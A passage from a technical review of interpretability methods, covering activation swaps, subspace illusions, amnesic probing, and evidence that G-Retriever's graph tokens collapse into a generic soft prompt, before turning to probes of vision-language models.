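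They applied the method to a difficult language task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers, as in "every baker eats no bread". The algorithm first determines the relation between matching phrases, for instance whether one object phrase is more general than the other, and then combines these relations. A fine-tuned BERT was 88.5% accurate, compared with 46.3% for an older type of network.

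For each step in the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues exchanged activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every exchange had the predicted effect. For nearly every step, they found a location in BERT where this group was substantial. The groups were much smaller for the older network.

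A probe for the relation between the two object phrases succeeded at nearly every location examined, and adjusting for a control task made no qualitative difference. But exchanges had the predicted effect at only a few locations, the best of which was in the fourth layer above the adjective in the first sentence. The probe would therefore have been almost no help in finding where the network used the relation.

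The size of these groups makes the evidence look stronger than it is, however. A group needed only one impactful pair to qualify, and an exchange in any other pair counts as a success if the network's answer stays the same. Geiger and colleagues also report the success rate for impactful pairs alone, which is a better measure. The match was partial in any case, so we can say that BERT follows the algorithm on some inputs but not that it does so in general.

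### Exchanging only part of a vector

A whole token may contain the edge C–D, the names of the nodes and much else. To test the edge alone, an experimenter could find the direction in the vector space that corresponds to it and swap only the component along that direction. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) used this method on activations inside ordinary language models, with unusually thorough controls.

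They gave models a false claim, such as that grass is purple, in either an authoritative form ("definitely purple") or a doubtful one (an "unverified rumor"). The models were much more likely to repeat the claim when it sounded authoritative. To find a direction $d$ for authority, they took the difference between average activations for authoritative and doubtful prompts in which the claim was true. They scaled $d$ to length one and applied it to the false claims:

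$$h'_{L}=h_{L}+\big(d^\top h_{H}-d^\top h_{L}\big)\,d,$$

where $h_L$ is the activation for the doubtful prompt and $h_H$ the activation for the authoritative one. The new activation $h'_L$ has the authoritative prompt's value along $d$ and is otherwise unchanged. They made the exchange in both directions and at eight layers.

Shih and colleagues report that this closed 68% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. These percentages add the effects of the two exchanges, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. In Qwen, each exchange moved the model's choices about a third of the way across the gap on average.

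As controls, they also swapped the component along other directions, chosen to vary about as much as real activations do. In Qwen, the authority direction had seven times the effect of the strongest control. In Llama, it had 2.9 times the effect of the strongest control of one kind but only 1.2 times that of the strongest control of another. They claim in the abstract that matched controls reproduce almost none of the shift, which is fair for Qwen but too strong for Llama.

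Exchanging more directions increased the effect but did not make the evidence more specific. With two directions instead of one, the average effect in Qwen rose from 33% to 69% of the gap. But when Shih and colleagues shuffled the authority labels before choosing the two directions, the effect was at least as large in all 99 attempts. Exchanging a larger subspace transfers more information of every kind, so its effect should be compared with that of other subspaces of the same size.

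A direction can also stop working when the subject changes. A direction found with questions about colours closed only 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for a direction found with questions about materials. In another experiment, a direction from questions about US states distinguished authoritative from doubtful prompts about countries almost perfectly, yet exchanging along it had almost no effect at any layer. That experiment changed one layer at a time, and changing several together might have had a larger effect, as it did in the colour task. An experimenter who finds a direction for an edge in the graph tokens of one set of graphs therefore has to test it again on another set.

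### Subspace illusions

Exchanging the component along a badly chosen direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't use the information. Model A from the earlier example ignores $t_2$, which contains the bit, and adds $t_1-10$, which is always zero without an intervention. Suppose we exchange only the component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, a direction that combines the two coordinates. A token of (10, 1) that receives its value from (10, −1) then becomes (9, 0), so the model adds −1 instead of zero.

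Model A's score falls from 2 to 1. The two tokens had the same first coordinate, and the model ignores the second, but the exchange turned a difference in the second into a change in the first, which normally never varies. If Model A computed $x+3(t_1-10)$ instead, the score would fall to −1, and the model would give the other input's answer. We would then wrongly conclude that it had read the bit from the token.

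Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023, calling it an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that their definition of an illusion also covers explanations researchers would want to accept, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from how the directions had been trained and evaluated. The dispute is partly about what counts as a good explanation, but the example gives two practical checks.

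One way to avoid this false effect is to swap the whole token. This gives Model A the token (10, −1), which leaves its score at 2, so the apparent effect disappears. Another is to choose the direction without using the model's answers. The difference between the average tokens for the two values of $s$ lies entirely along $t_2$, and swapping along that direction has no effect on Model A. Shih and colleagues found their authority direction this way. A direction trained to change the answer as much as possible is riskier, because training can select inputs that affect the model but never vary in practice.

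The same example shows why adding a vector is weaker evidence than exchanging natural values. Subtracting 5 from $t_1$ would make Model A answer "no" every time. This shows that the coordinate can influence the answer, but not that it does so at the values it naturally takes.

### Removing information

Harding's condition for use requires an edit that removes one property and leaves all others unchanged. The best-known attempt at such an edit is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and a case in which it fails.

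1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses, by projecting the activations onto the space at right angles to them.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activations, and measure its accuracy.
5. Compare the drop with the drop after removing the same number of random directions.

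If accuracy falls much further than in the random comparison, the model presumably needed the property. The original argument was that the model didn't use the property if accuracy doesn't fall.

Rozanova and colleagues tested this argument on a task where the right answer depends on which of two nouns is more general and whether the context reverses the inference. "I ate apples" implies "I ate fruit", but negation reverses the inference, so "I didn't eat fruit" implies "I didn't eat apples". One version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, was 79.8% accurate. Removing the relation between the nouns cut a probe's accuracy from 81% to 40%, but the model's own accuracy stayed at 79.8%. Removing both the noun relation and the effect of context didn't change the model's accuracy either.

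They then removed information about the correct answer itself. A probe's accuracy fell from 78% to 41%, while the model's fell only to 78.2%. The model could not classify sentences this accurately without any information about the answer, so the removal must have failed in some way. The same removal reduced accuracy by 16.5 points in a second version of RoBERTa, so it did not fail in every model.

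Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the activations contain the information redundantly and that the procedure removed too little of it. They also say that the final classification layer is linear, which would mean it can use only information that a linear probe can find. These two claims are hard to reconcile with the results, because a linear layer that is still 78% accurate is itself a successful linear probe. Either the repeated training stopped too early or the part of the model that classifies the sentences is not fully linear.

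The comparison with random directions didn't help. Removing a few random directions from such a large vector never affected accuracy, so removing a property that the model uses could easily do no more damage. The problem would be just as severe for graph tokens, because a single edge has only two possible values and the token has thousands of coordinates.

Their alternative, mnestic probing, keeps only the directions the probes found and removes everything else. As they added these directions one at a time, the model's accuracy rose faster and more steadily than with random directions. This difference appeared for the relation between the nouns and for the correct answer, but not clearly for the effect of the context. The method requires many comparisons with random directions, because as few as three of them sometimes restored full accuracy.

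### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well such edits work as intended. BERT had to choose the right verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree in number with the subject ("boy") rather than the nearer noun ("keys"). The researchers edited BERT's activations to change or remove the subject's number, then used separately trained probes to check the result.

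Completeness measures whether the edit reached its target. Let $\hat P$ be the probe's prediction after the edit and $P^*$ the intended one. For an edit that replaces one value with another,

$$\text{completeness}=1-\delta(\hat P,P^*),$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones. If the edit should make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.9. For an edit that removes the number, the probe should give even odds. A prediction of 90% to 10% would then score only 0.2, after rescaling so that the worst case is 0.

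Selectivity measures whether the probe's prediction about the nearer noun stayed the same. This differs from the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined for probes. Canby and colleagues combine completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$ into a reliability score, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either one is low. The table shows results for BERT's final layer.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
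|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (used in amnesic probing) | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same probes. The only difference is that AlterRep moves the activations to the other value's side, while INLP removes the probes' directions. Replacement was more reliable than removal in nearly every layer, although the nonlinear methods did better than AlterRep in the first nine layers.

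Canby and colleagues argue that this weakens a common objection to the approach. Critics had shown that edits could leave the property recoverable or damage other properties. But they had tested only linear removal, and had mostly asked whether a model could learn, with further training, to use what was left. Interpreting the existing model requires knowing what it does with the edited activations without that training.

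They also suggest why removal scores so badly. Changing "boy" to "boys" produces an ordinary sentence, but no English sentence has a subject with its number removed. The checking probes were therefore not trained on activations of that kind, and their predictions may be unreliable. If so, some of the low completeness comes from the probes rather than from the edit. The selectivity scores cover only one other property, so an edit could damage the meaning of the sentence without lowering them.

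AlterRep also had the clearest effect on BERT's answers. In most settings, BERT's accuracy fell from 98.6% to nearly zero. If BERT had only lost the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, it should have been right about half the time. Instead, it chose the wrong verb almost every time, which means that it used the new value.

### Tokens unlike any in training

Mean replacement has the same weakness as removal, since the average of many tokens may resemble none of them. In the earlier example, the mean token is (10, 0), but $t_2$ is always +1 or −1 in training. Suppose Model C computes $x\,t_2^2$. Because $t_2^2$ is 1 for every training token, the answer depends only on the text. Mean replacement sets $t_2^2$ to 0 and reduces accuracy to chance, so the model appears to have used the bit. A token swap leaves accuracy at 100%, because $t_2^2$ is 1 for both possible tokens.

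A drop in performance after mean replacement needs to be confirmed by swapping in a real token. The swap may pair that token with a text it would never accompany in training. Editing the token and text together avoids this mismatch, but then the test can't separate their effects.

Removing the text also puts a system in conditions it wasn't trained on. Di Francesco and colleagues acknowledge this and say they read the results as a comparison between models on the same questions. But they also use the drop in score to judge how much a model relies on the text, and some of that drop could come from the unfamiliar prompt. A safer test compares the original token with a swapped one, leaving the text out in both cases. If the swapped token does worse by more than scores vary between repeated runs, the missing text can't be the whole explanation.

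### Backup routes

A model can use a token and still answer correctly without it if the same information reaches the answer by another route. Suppose Model D computes $2x+(t_1-10)+2t_2$, and its score is normally $6s$. If we swap in a token with the opposite bit, the score is $4s-2s=2s$, so the answer is still correct. If we instead remove the text and keep the original token, the score is also $2s$, and the answer is again correct. From either test alone, we might conclude that the model doesn't need the channel we changed. But if we remove the text and then swap the token, the model's answer matches the new token's bit every time.

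Di Francesco and colleagues call graph use "masked" when it affects answers clearly only after text removal. In Model D's case, it is possible to detect the token's influence without removing the text, by measuring confidence. If the model converts its score into a probability with the logistic function, a swap with the opposite bit lowers the probability of the correct answer from 99.8% to 88.1%. Di Francesco and colleagues use the corresponding measure for language models, the average change in the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer:

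$$\Delta_{\text{NLL}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\text{NLL}_i(\text{changed token})-\text{NLL}_i(\text{original token})\big].$$

A positive value means that the change made the correct answers less likely. It does not show which answers became more likely, and an unfamiliar token could lower the model's confidence for reasons unrelated to the graph. For an edited edge, comparing the probabilities of the original answer and the newly predicted one would be better. If the model reads the edge, probability should move from the original answer to the new one, even when the text keeps the original answer more likely.

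A prefix can also hold the same information in more than one place. If two vectors both contain the edge C–D, swapping only one of them may leave the answer unchanged. Diaz's exchange of keys between Cartridges has a similar limitation, because the values stayed in place and may have been enough to answer many questions. A null result from changing one part is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use what that part contains, so the experimenter should change each part separately and then all of them together.

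## What do the tests show when all are run on the same graph tokens?

Di Francesco and colleagues ran a constant-token control, a probe and a full set of interventions, all on G-Retriever's graph tokens. They found that the tokens for different graphs are almost the same vector, which they call token collapse, and that this vector works mainly as a generic soft prompt. When they trained tokens that differ between graphs, the model used the differences in only some cases.

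### How G-Retriever presents a graph

He et al. designed G-Retriever for graphs too large to write out in a prompt. A frozen text encoder turns the question and the text of every node and edge into vectors. The nodes and edges most similar to the question receive positive scores, and an algorithm looks for the connected subgraph with the highest total score after subtracting a penalty for each edge. On one benchmark, this shortens the written graph from about 100,600 tokens to 610 on average.

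The language model, Llama-2-7B, receives this subgraph twice, as the graph token and then as text, followed by the question. Training adjusts the graph network and the projector to make the correct answer more probable, while the language model stays frozen. If the text is enough to find the answer, this objective does not require the token to distinguish one graph from another.

There are three benchmarks:

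- **ExplaGraphs** asks whether one argument supports or counters another. Each graph links about five everyday concepts, so the prompt includes all of it. The test set has 554 questions.
- **SceneGraphs** asks about the objects in a picture and how they relate. The interventions used the first 2,000 test questions.
- **WebQSP** asks factual questions about Freebase, a large database of facts. It has 1,628 test questions, and a response is correct if it contains one of the accepted answers.

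### How large an effect must be

When Di Francesco and colleagues ran the same weights on the same WebQSP questions a second time, 63.2% of the answer strings changed and the score fell by 1.04 points. The graph network adds numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the graph token by about 0.0000001, enough to change the wording of many answers. Most of these changes don't affect whether the answer is correct.

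A low p-value does not rule out this kind of noise. In one control, a small network computed the token from the question instead of the graph, and the tokens were identical to within 0.0003. Swapping them still lowered the score by 1.72 points, with a p-value of 0.015.

They therefore count an effect as resolved only if it is larger than two points and its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value comes from McNemar's test, which compares how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. They require changes in the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer to exceed 0.03, about a hundred times the difference between two identical runs.

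This rule is better at preventing false alarms than at finding small effects. On ExplaGraphs, for example, one version of the system lost 3.07 points after a token swap, but the p-value was still above 0.1. An unresolved effect on that benchmark could therefore be several points. They also measured the noise only on WebQSP.

### Nearly identical tokens

The average cosine similarity between the tokens of different inputs was between 0.985 and 0.998 in nine configurations, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. The configurations covered the three benchmarks, three kinds of graph network, and two language models, one of them also with LoRA. The graph networks' output vectors had cosines of only 0.423 to 0.693, so most of the similarity arises in the projector.

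Each token is the sum of the average token and a part specific to its input. The specific part is 4–12% as long as the average token, but the average token is 22 to 97 times as long as a typical word embedding. So on SceneGraphs, the specific part is about seven times as long as a word embedding. Llama-2 rescales its vectors before each layer, which shrinks the specific part along with the rest. The model might still detect it, but we can't tell from the cosine alone.

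### What happens when the token changes

The table shows G-Retriever's scores with Llama-2-7B and how many points they shift when the token changes but all the weights stay fixed. The last two rows show separately trained systems that receive the graph as text but never compute a token from it.

| Condition | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original token | 85.56 | 81.35 | 70.33 |
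| Mean replacement | −0.18 | −0.35 | −1.84 |
| Token swap | −1.26 | −1.20 | −0.92 |
| Source swap | −1.08 | −1.10 | −0.55 |
| Zero replacement | −81.95 | −70.05 | −59.64 |
| Constant-token control | 85.56 | 81.40 | 71.25 |
| Ordinary soft prompt | 60.60 | 70.22 | 52.21 |

Replacing the graph token with the mean token or another graph's token had no clear effect on the scores. Changing only the nodes, edges or relations in the graph used to compute the token changed the scores by less than one point. The largest effect of mean replacement was a drop of 1.84 points on WebQSP, which is probably noise despite a p-value of 0.03. When Di Francesco and colleagues used the mean of the test tokens instead of the training tokens, the score rose by 0.37 points.

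Replacing the graph token with zeros lowered accuracy on ExplaGraphs to 3.61%. The task has only two possible answers, so the model must have mostly stopped giving either of them. Shrinking the token to the length of a typical word embedding, without changing its direction, lowered accuracy to the same level. The model therefore needs the part that all the tokens share, at roughly the length it had in training.

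The constant-token control shows that this shared part doesn't have to come from a graph. However, the tie on ExplaGraphs is partly luck, because four G-Retriever models trained from different starting values scored between 85.56 and 89.71, and the table shows the lowest score. A fair comparison would need several constant-token models too. The interventions are more convincing on this point, because neither mean replacement nor a token swap had a resolved effect in any of the four G-Retriever models.

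Most of the graph information comes from the text. Without the written graph, G-Retriever's accuracy fell to 66.43% on ExplaGraphs, 30.20% on SceneGraphs and 41.34% on WebQSP. Replacing the original token with the mean token then changed these scores by at most 1.04 points, so the model made little use of the original token's graph-specific information even when the text was missing. On WebQSP, the constant-token model scored 42.57% without the text, slightly more than G-Retriever.

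### Why the tokens collapse

Part of the explanation is the logistic function $\sigma$ in the middle of the projector. Its outputs are always positive, and for inputs $x$ near zero they are approximately

$$\sigma(x)\approx \tfrac12+\tfrac14x.$$

The projector's last layer therefore receives roughly one half in every coordinate, plus a quarter of the part that varies between graphs. Di Francesco and colleagues put 500 random vectors of length 10 through an untrained projector, and the outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, so some collapse is present before training starts.

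They tested this explanation on ExplaGraphs by replacing the logistic function with GELU, which gives outputs near zero for inputs near zero. They also compared a graph network trained on the answers with a frozen one that had been trained separately to give different graphs different vectors.

| Graph network | Function in projector | Token cosine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answers | Logistic | 0.997 | 85.56% |
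| Trained on the answers | GELU | 0.914 | 73.29% |
| Trained separately, frozen | Logistic | 0.992 | 84.48% |
| Trained separately, frozen | GELU | 0.323 | 57.76% |

Only changing both reduced the cosine substantially. The paper links collapse to the projector and training on the answers, but notes that the experiment doesn't isolate either as the sole cause. A later system, GraSP, also has collapsed tokens, although its projector uses the hyperbolic tangent, which is centred on zero.

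In these four runs, accuracy was higher the more alike the tokens were. If the token mainly works by putting the model in the right state to answer, changing it from graph to graph interferes with that. This would explain why it is hard to use a single token as both a prompt and a description of a graph.

### Tokens that differ

Di Francesco and colleagues gave the two jobs to separate tokens and trained them in two stages. In the first stage, the graph network learns without the language model. It receives the graph and the question, and its output $h_i$ should resemble $s_i$, a frozen text encoder's vector for a target text. The loss for one example is

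$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h_i,s_i)/\kappa}}{e^{\cos(h_i,s_i)/\kappa}+\sum_j e^{\cos(h_i,s_j)/\kappa}},$$

where the $s_j$ are about 2,000 targets from other examples and $\kappa$ is a constant, set to 0.07. The loss is low only if $h_i$ is much closer to its own target than to the others, so the same output for every graph would do badly. The target is the answer on WebQSP and a full answer sentence on SceneGraphs. ExplaGraphs has only two answers, which could not tell hundreds of graphs apart, so there the target is the written graph.

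The second stage freezes the graph network and trains a GELU projector for the graph token, along with a separate constant token that acts as the soft prompt. With Llama-2, the average cosine similarity between graph tokens fell to 0.142 or less.

They also trained versions without the question in the first stage, or without the node features, which carry the names of the concepts, objects or entities. The table shows how changing the graph token affects each version when the written graph is still in the prompt.

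| Benchmark | Version | Score | Mean replacement | Token swap | Source swap | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Full | 69.90 | −3.13 | −2.15 | −1.97 | Masked |
| WebQSP | No node features | 72.73 | −6.14 | −5.65 | −1.97 | Prior |
| WebQSP | No question | 69.84 | −0.06 | −3.69 | −2.33 | Used |
| SceneGraphs | Full | 72.50 | −1.40 | −3.40 | −5.30 | Used |
| SceneGraphs | No node features | 79.65 | −5.75 | −9.60 | +0.35 | Prior |
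| SceneGraphs | No question | 76.35 | −1.15 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Masked |
| ExplaGraphs | Full | 85.74 | +0.36 | −0.54 | −1.44 | Decodable |
| ExplaGraphs | No node features | 84.48 | +3.07 | 0.00 | −0.36 | Decodable |
| ExplaGraphs | No question | 87.55 | +1.08 | +0.90 | +1.26 | Decodable |

In their diagnoses, "used" means that a source swap has a resolved effect, and "masked" means that it has one only after they remove the written graph. "Prior" means that the model uses the token for information about the question or the likely answer, but the graph has no resolved effect. "Decodable" means that a probe can recover graph information, but changing the graph has no resolved effect. They call G-Retriever's original tokens "soft prompts".

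**The graph was recoverable from the tokens, but the model didn't use it.** In the probe results above, the full system's ExplaGraphs tokens gave a median rank of 41, against 139 for a constant token. Yet a source swap had no resolved effect on accuracy, with or without the written graph, and it barely changed the likelihood of the correct answer (+0.0032). The probe's success is unsurprising because the first stage of training taught the graph network to match the same text vectors that the probe has to predict.

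On SceneGraphs, giving the model a token from the wrong graph (the source swap) lowered its score by 5.30 points and raised the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer by 0.1665, the largest such effect in the study. The model was clearly sensitive to the graph behind the token, but it scored almost nine points below G-Retriever. Mean replacement lowered the score by only 1.40 points, a difference that was not resolved, and made the correct answers slightly more likely. The right graph's token was therefore hardly better than an average token.

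Memorisation in the first stage may explain this. The graph network ranked the correct target first for about 90% of training examples but only about half of new ones. In the second stage, the token therefore nearly identified the correct answers to the training examples, so the system could learn to rely on it more than its accuracy on new examples justified. Di Francesco and colleagues tested this by training the two stages on separate halves of the data. The SceneGraphs score rose to 76.90 and 77.55 in two runs, despite the smaller training sets. Corrupting the nodes had lowered the standard version's score by 5.10 points, but it changed these scores by −1.05 and +1.00, neither distinguishable from zero. Swapping tokens still lowered the scores by 4.45 and 2.45 points, so the model continued to use the token, but perhaps mainly for its information about the question.

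Without node features, the SceneGraphs token had no object names, yet the system scored 79.65. A probe ranked the correct question at a median of 8th among 1,000 candidates. The token swap lowered the score by 9.60 points, while the source swap made no resolved difference, so the model was using something that came from the question, either the question itself or a likely answer. Someone who ran only the token swap could easily have mistaken the drop for the best evidence that the model read the graph.

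The first stage trains the token to guess the answer, and the benefit may come from that guess. But it could also come from the order of the prompt. The model normally processes the written graph before the question, so a token that carries the question could help it pick out the relevant parts of the graph. Putting the question before the written graph would test this, because the token should then help less.

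### Nodes rather than edges

The SceneGraphs result shows that the model uses information from the graph, but not that it uses the graph's structure. Replacing the node features lowered the score by 5.10 points, while rewiring all the edges lowered it by 1.05, which could not be distinguished from zero. With the smaller language model Qwen2.5-3B, the drops were 4.40 and 1.65 points. On WebQSP, the version without the question lost 2.09 points when the nodes changed and 0.49 when the edges changed.

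Rewiring the edges had an effect distinguishable from noise in only two systems, both with a single graph token and no separate soft prompt. On SceneGraphs, rewiring lowered one system's score by 2.45 points, while changing the nodes lowered it by 8.90. On ExplaGraphs, rewiring lowered the other system's score by 6.14 points, but even before rewiring that system scored below the 58.8% it would get by always giving the more common answer.

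The tokens therefore seem to give the model more information about which things are in a graph than about how they are connected. The tests don't rule out that the model uses edge information from the tokens, because many SceneGraphs questions don't depend on the edges and the correct edges were still in the text. A better test would select questions about relations, remove the text and then rewire the edges.

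### The Qwen exceptions

Collapsed tokens can still affect the model's answers. With Qwen2.5-3B on ExplaGraphs, G-Retriever's tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.998, yet a source swap lowered accuracy by 4.51 points, and this effect was resolved. Di Francesco and colleagues conclude that the model can be sensitive to the little variation that remains.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In G-Retriever, a token swap is equivalent to a source swap, and it lowered accuracy by only 2.17 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Without the written graph, G-Retriever's accuracy rose from 74.37% to 78.88%, and mean replacement then made no difference.

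The second exception is another Qwen model on WebQSP. With the text present, no intervention on its collapsed token had a resolved effect. With the text removed, mean replacement lowered the score by 3.75 points and a token swap lowered it by 2.09, and both effects meet the rule. A Qwen model trained with a different budget showed a similar drop after the token swap (2.03 points, p = 0.051) but none after mean replacement.

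In that second model, with the text present, both swaps also raised the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer by about 0.073, well above the threshold of 0.03. The paper attributes this to general sensitivity to a changed token, because the two swaps had nearly identical effects. But equivalent swaps should have nearly identical effects even if the model reads the graph, so this collapsed token may convey some graph information.

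These labels should not be relied on too much, because similar drops with the repaired tokens received different labels. With Qwen on WebQSP, a source swap lowered the full two-token system's score by 2.09 points, or 34 questions, and the diagnosis is "used". With Llama-2, the swap lowered the score of the version without node features by 32 questions (p = 0.035), but that does not count as graph use.

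On SceneGraphs, Qwen also showed the reverse of the ExplaGraphs result. A source swap of the repaired token lowered the score by 6.50 points, but the probe could hardly recover the graph description from the token. Its median rank was 450, compared with 500 for a constant token. The model can evidently use content that this linear probe misses.

### How far the result extends

Many graph-token systems put several tokens in the prompt, which might prevent collapse by leaving more room for information about the graph. Di Francesco and colleagues tested six configurations of three later methods on WebQSP, with between one and 100 tokens per graph. After averaging each graph's tokens, they found a cosine similarity between graphs of at least 0.998 in every configuration, so the tokens had collapsed even in the highest-scoring one, which scored 81.45. When the prompt also included the written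 graph, token swaps, source swaps and mean replacement had no detectable effect.

This comparison used one training run per configuration and did not measure likelihoods. All the methods received the subgraphs that G-Retriever retrieved, so two of them were adaptations rather than full reproductions. The comparison is good evidence that collapse is common among such systems, but not that every graph token collapses.

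The study is a preprint from October 2026, and its main experiments cover one system and two fairly small language models. It reports hundreds of comparisons without adjusting the p-values for multiple testing, so some isolated significant effects are probably due to chance. The main result, that changing G-Retriever's tokens has little effect with Llama-2, doesn't depend on any single comparison. It held on three benchmarks, with three graph networks and in several training runs.

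### The original evidence for G-Retriever

He et al. had concluded that the graph token and the written graph complement each other, because their full system scored 70.49 on WebQSP, compared with 54.62 without the graph encoder and 56.96 without the written graph.

These scores don't show that the graph in the token contributed anything. In the later study, a constant token scored 71.25 on WebQSP and an ordinary soft prompt scored 52.21, although neither contained any information about the particular graph. The constant token goes through a projector, and its system has about 10.5 million trainable parameters, compared with 40,960 for the soft prompt. Training the prompt differently can therefore produce a 19-point gap. Comparing G-Retriever with the constant token avoids this problem because both use the same projector.

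Their scores for a token without the written graph are harder to dismiss. In their experiments, GraphToken scored 85.08% on ExplaGraphs, almost the same as G-Retriever. The token may carry the graph when training gives the model no other source, or the arguments in each question may be enough to answer it. The later study's question-only control, whose token is made without a graph, was trained with the written graph but still scored 77.62% without it. Testing whether the token adds graph information would require a comparison with a constant token trained without the written graph, which is missing.

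He et al. also asked models to name the nodes and edges that supported their answers, and checked 100 responses from each model by hand. With only a trained graph prompt, 31% of the nodes and 12% of the edges the model named were really in the graph. With G-Retriever, which also supplies the text, the figures were 77% and 76%. They presented this as evidence that retrieval reduces invented answers. It also suggests that the model could read few individual edges from the graph prompt, although a model may fail to list edges that it can use in other ways.

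### Training tokens to reconstruct the graph

If training on answers doesn't require the token to preserve the graph, one remedy is to add a loss that does. *Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method, called RGLM. It represents a node and its neighbours as a sequence of tokens, one for each place in a tree of fixed shape. Small additional networks are trained to reconstruct the graph from the language model's outputs at these tokens' positions. Training also updates the projector and, through LoRA, the language model.

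RGLM-Decoder uses one network to reconstruct each node's text features and another to predict which pairs of nodes have an edge. Two other versions of RGLM reconstruct vectors produced by a separately trained graph network. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of RGLM-Decoder and LLaGA, an earlier system that represents neighbours in the same way but trains only on text answers.

| Task | Dataset | LLaGA | RGLM-Decoder |
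|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a node | Cora | 88.75 | 89.85 |
| Classify a node | PubMed | 90.34 | 91.15 |
| Classify a node | Arxiv | 74.61 | 75.00 |
| Predict a link | Cora | 82.21 | 88.97 |
| Predict a link | PubMed | 91.78 | 94.84 |

The gains are larger for links than for categories, as one would expect if the model had learned more about edges. But linked papers tend to share a topic, so better use of the text features could also improve link prediction. In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues removed the separately trained graph network from the other two versions, so they reconstructed only text features. These versions still did better than training without reconstruction in most cases, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on structure.

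Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. They prove that the graph tokens cannot add more information about the next word than the tokens' hidden states contain about the graph. Reconstruction is meant to raise this limit, but a higher limit does not guarantee that the tokens will add more information about the next word.

The reconstruction networks are in effect probes whose loss is part of training. They make the graph recoverable from the language model's outputs at the graph token positions. If these outputs come from the final layer, later positions don't use them, because attention in each layer uses the previous layer's outputs. But the loss also changes earlier layers, whose outputs later positions do use, so it may still help the model use the graph. The model also attends more to graph tokens than LLaGA does, but this doesn't establish that it uses the graph's edges.

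RGLM has not yet passed the tests that G-Retriever failed. Its main experiments report task scores, ablations and attention weights, but no mean replacement, source swap or constant-token control. RGLM's sequence has a separate token for each place in the tree, so it would allow a more precise test than G-Retriever does. An experimenter could exchange one neighbour for another, keep all the weights fixed, and check whether only the predictions about those two links change. Running this test on models trained with and without the reconstruction loss would show whether the loss makes the model use the graph or only makes the graph easier to recover.

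## When do adapter tokens carry information that the model does not read out?

On ExplaGraphs, a probe could recover a description of the graph from the adapter tokens, but the model didn't use the graph content in them. Researchers have reported many more such gaps in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In some cases the model really does fail to read out the information. In others, the gap comes partly from comparing a probe trained on the task with a model that wasn't.

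### From image patches to an answer

A vision encoder divides an image into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each. A projector then turns these vectors into tokens, as it does for graphs, but an image usually yields hundreds of tokens rather than one. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) examines PaliGemma, which turns a 448 by 448 pixel image into 1,024 tokens. Developers usually train the language model on images as well, so unlike G-Retriever's frozen model, it can learn to read the image tokens.

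In most of these models the image comes before the question. Since positions attend only to earlier ones, the vectors at the image positions can't depend on the question at any layer. They can hold the colour of every object in the picture, but the model has to pick out the relevant object when it processes the question.

The basic experiment uses questions with known answers. Researchers record the model's answers, then train probes to predict the correct answers from the vectors at the encoder's output, the image tokens, and the last position of the prompt (the answer position). When the model is wrong, the places where probes succeed suggest where the information was lost.

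| Encoder | Image tokens | Answer position | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recoverable | Not recoverable | Not recoverable | The encoder missed it |
| Recoverable | Not recoverable | Not recoverable | The projector lost it |
| Recoverable | Recoverable | Not recoverable | The language model didn't find or combine it |
| Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable | The language model didn't turn it into an answer |

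The table is accurate only if the probes find all the information present. A probe that receives one patch at a time may miss a fact that is spread over several patches.

### Arrows in diagrams

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) drew diagrams of five labelled nodes connected by arrows and asked Qwen3-VL-8B eleven kinds of question about them. The model was 95.5% accurate at naming the colour of node A and 81.2% accurate at judging whether an edge connected A and B. But it was only 53.9% accurate on which way the edge pointed and 55.9% accurate on whether a two-step path led from A to B, where guessing would give 50%.

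The researchers trained linear probes on individual patches at every layer. Some of the early probes reached 100% accuracy by decoding the colour of whatever node was in the patch, whether or not it was node A. To prevent this, the researchers added diagrams with no node A, for which the correct output was "absent".

After this correction, a node's colour and shape were recoverable from patches near the node. Facts about edges were recoverable only at close to chance level from the encoder and the image tokens, and became clearly recoverable only at the words of the question that name A and B. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the model has the relevant signals but has difficulty using them. This conclusion needs qualifying for the direction of an edge, because no single image token seems to contain the answer in a linear form. The model computes a partial result from the tokens as it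 processes the question, but this result does not determine its answer.

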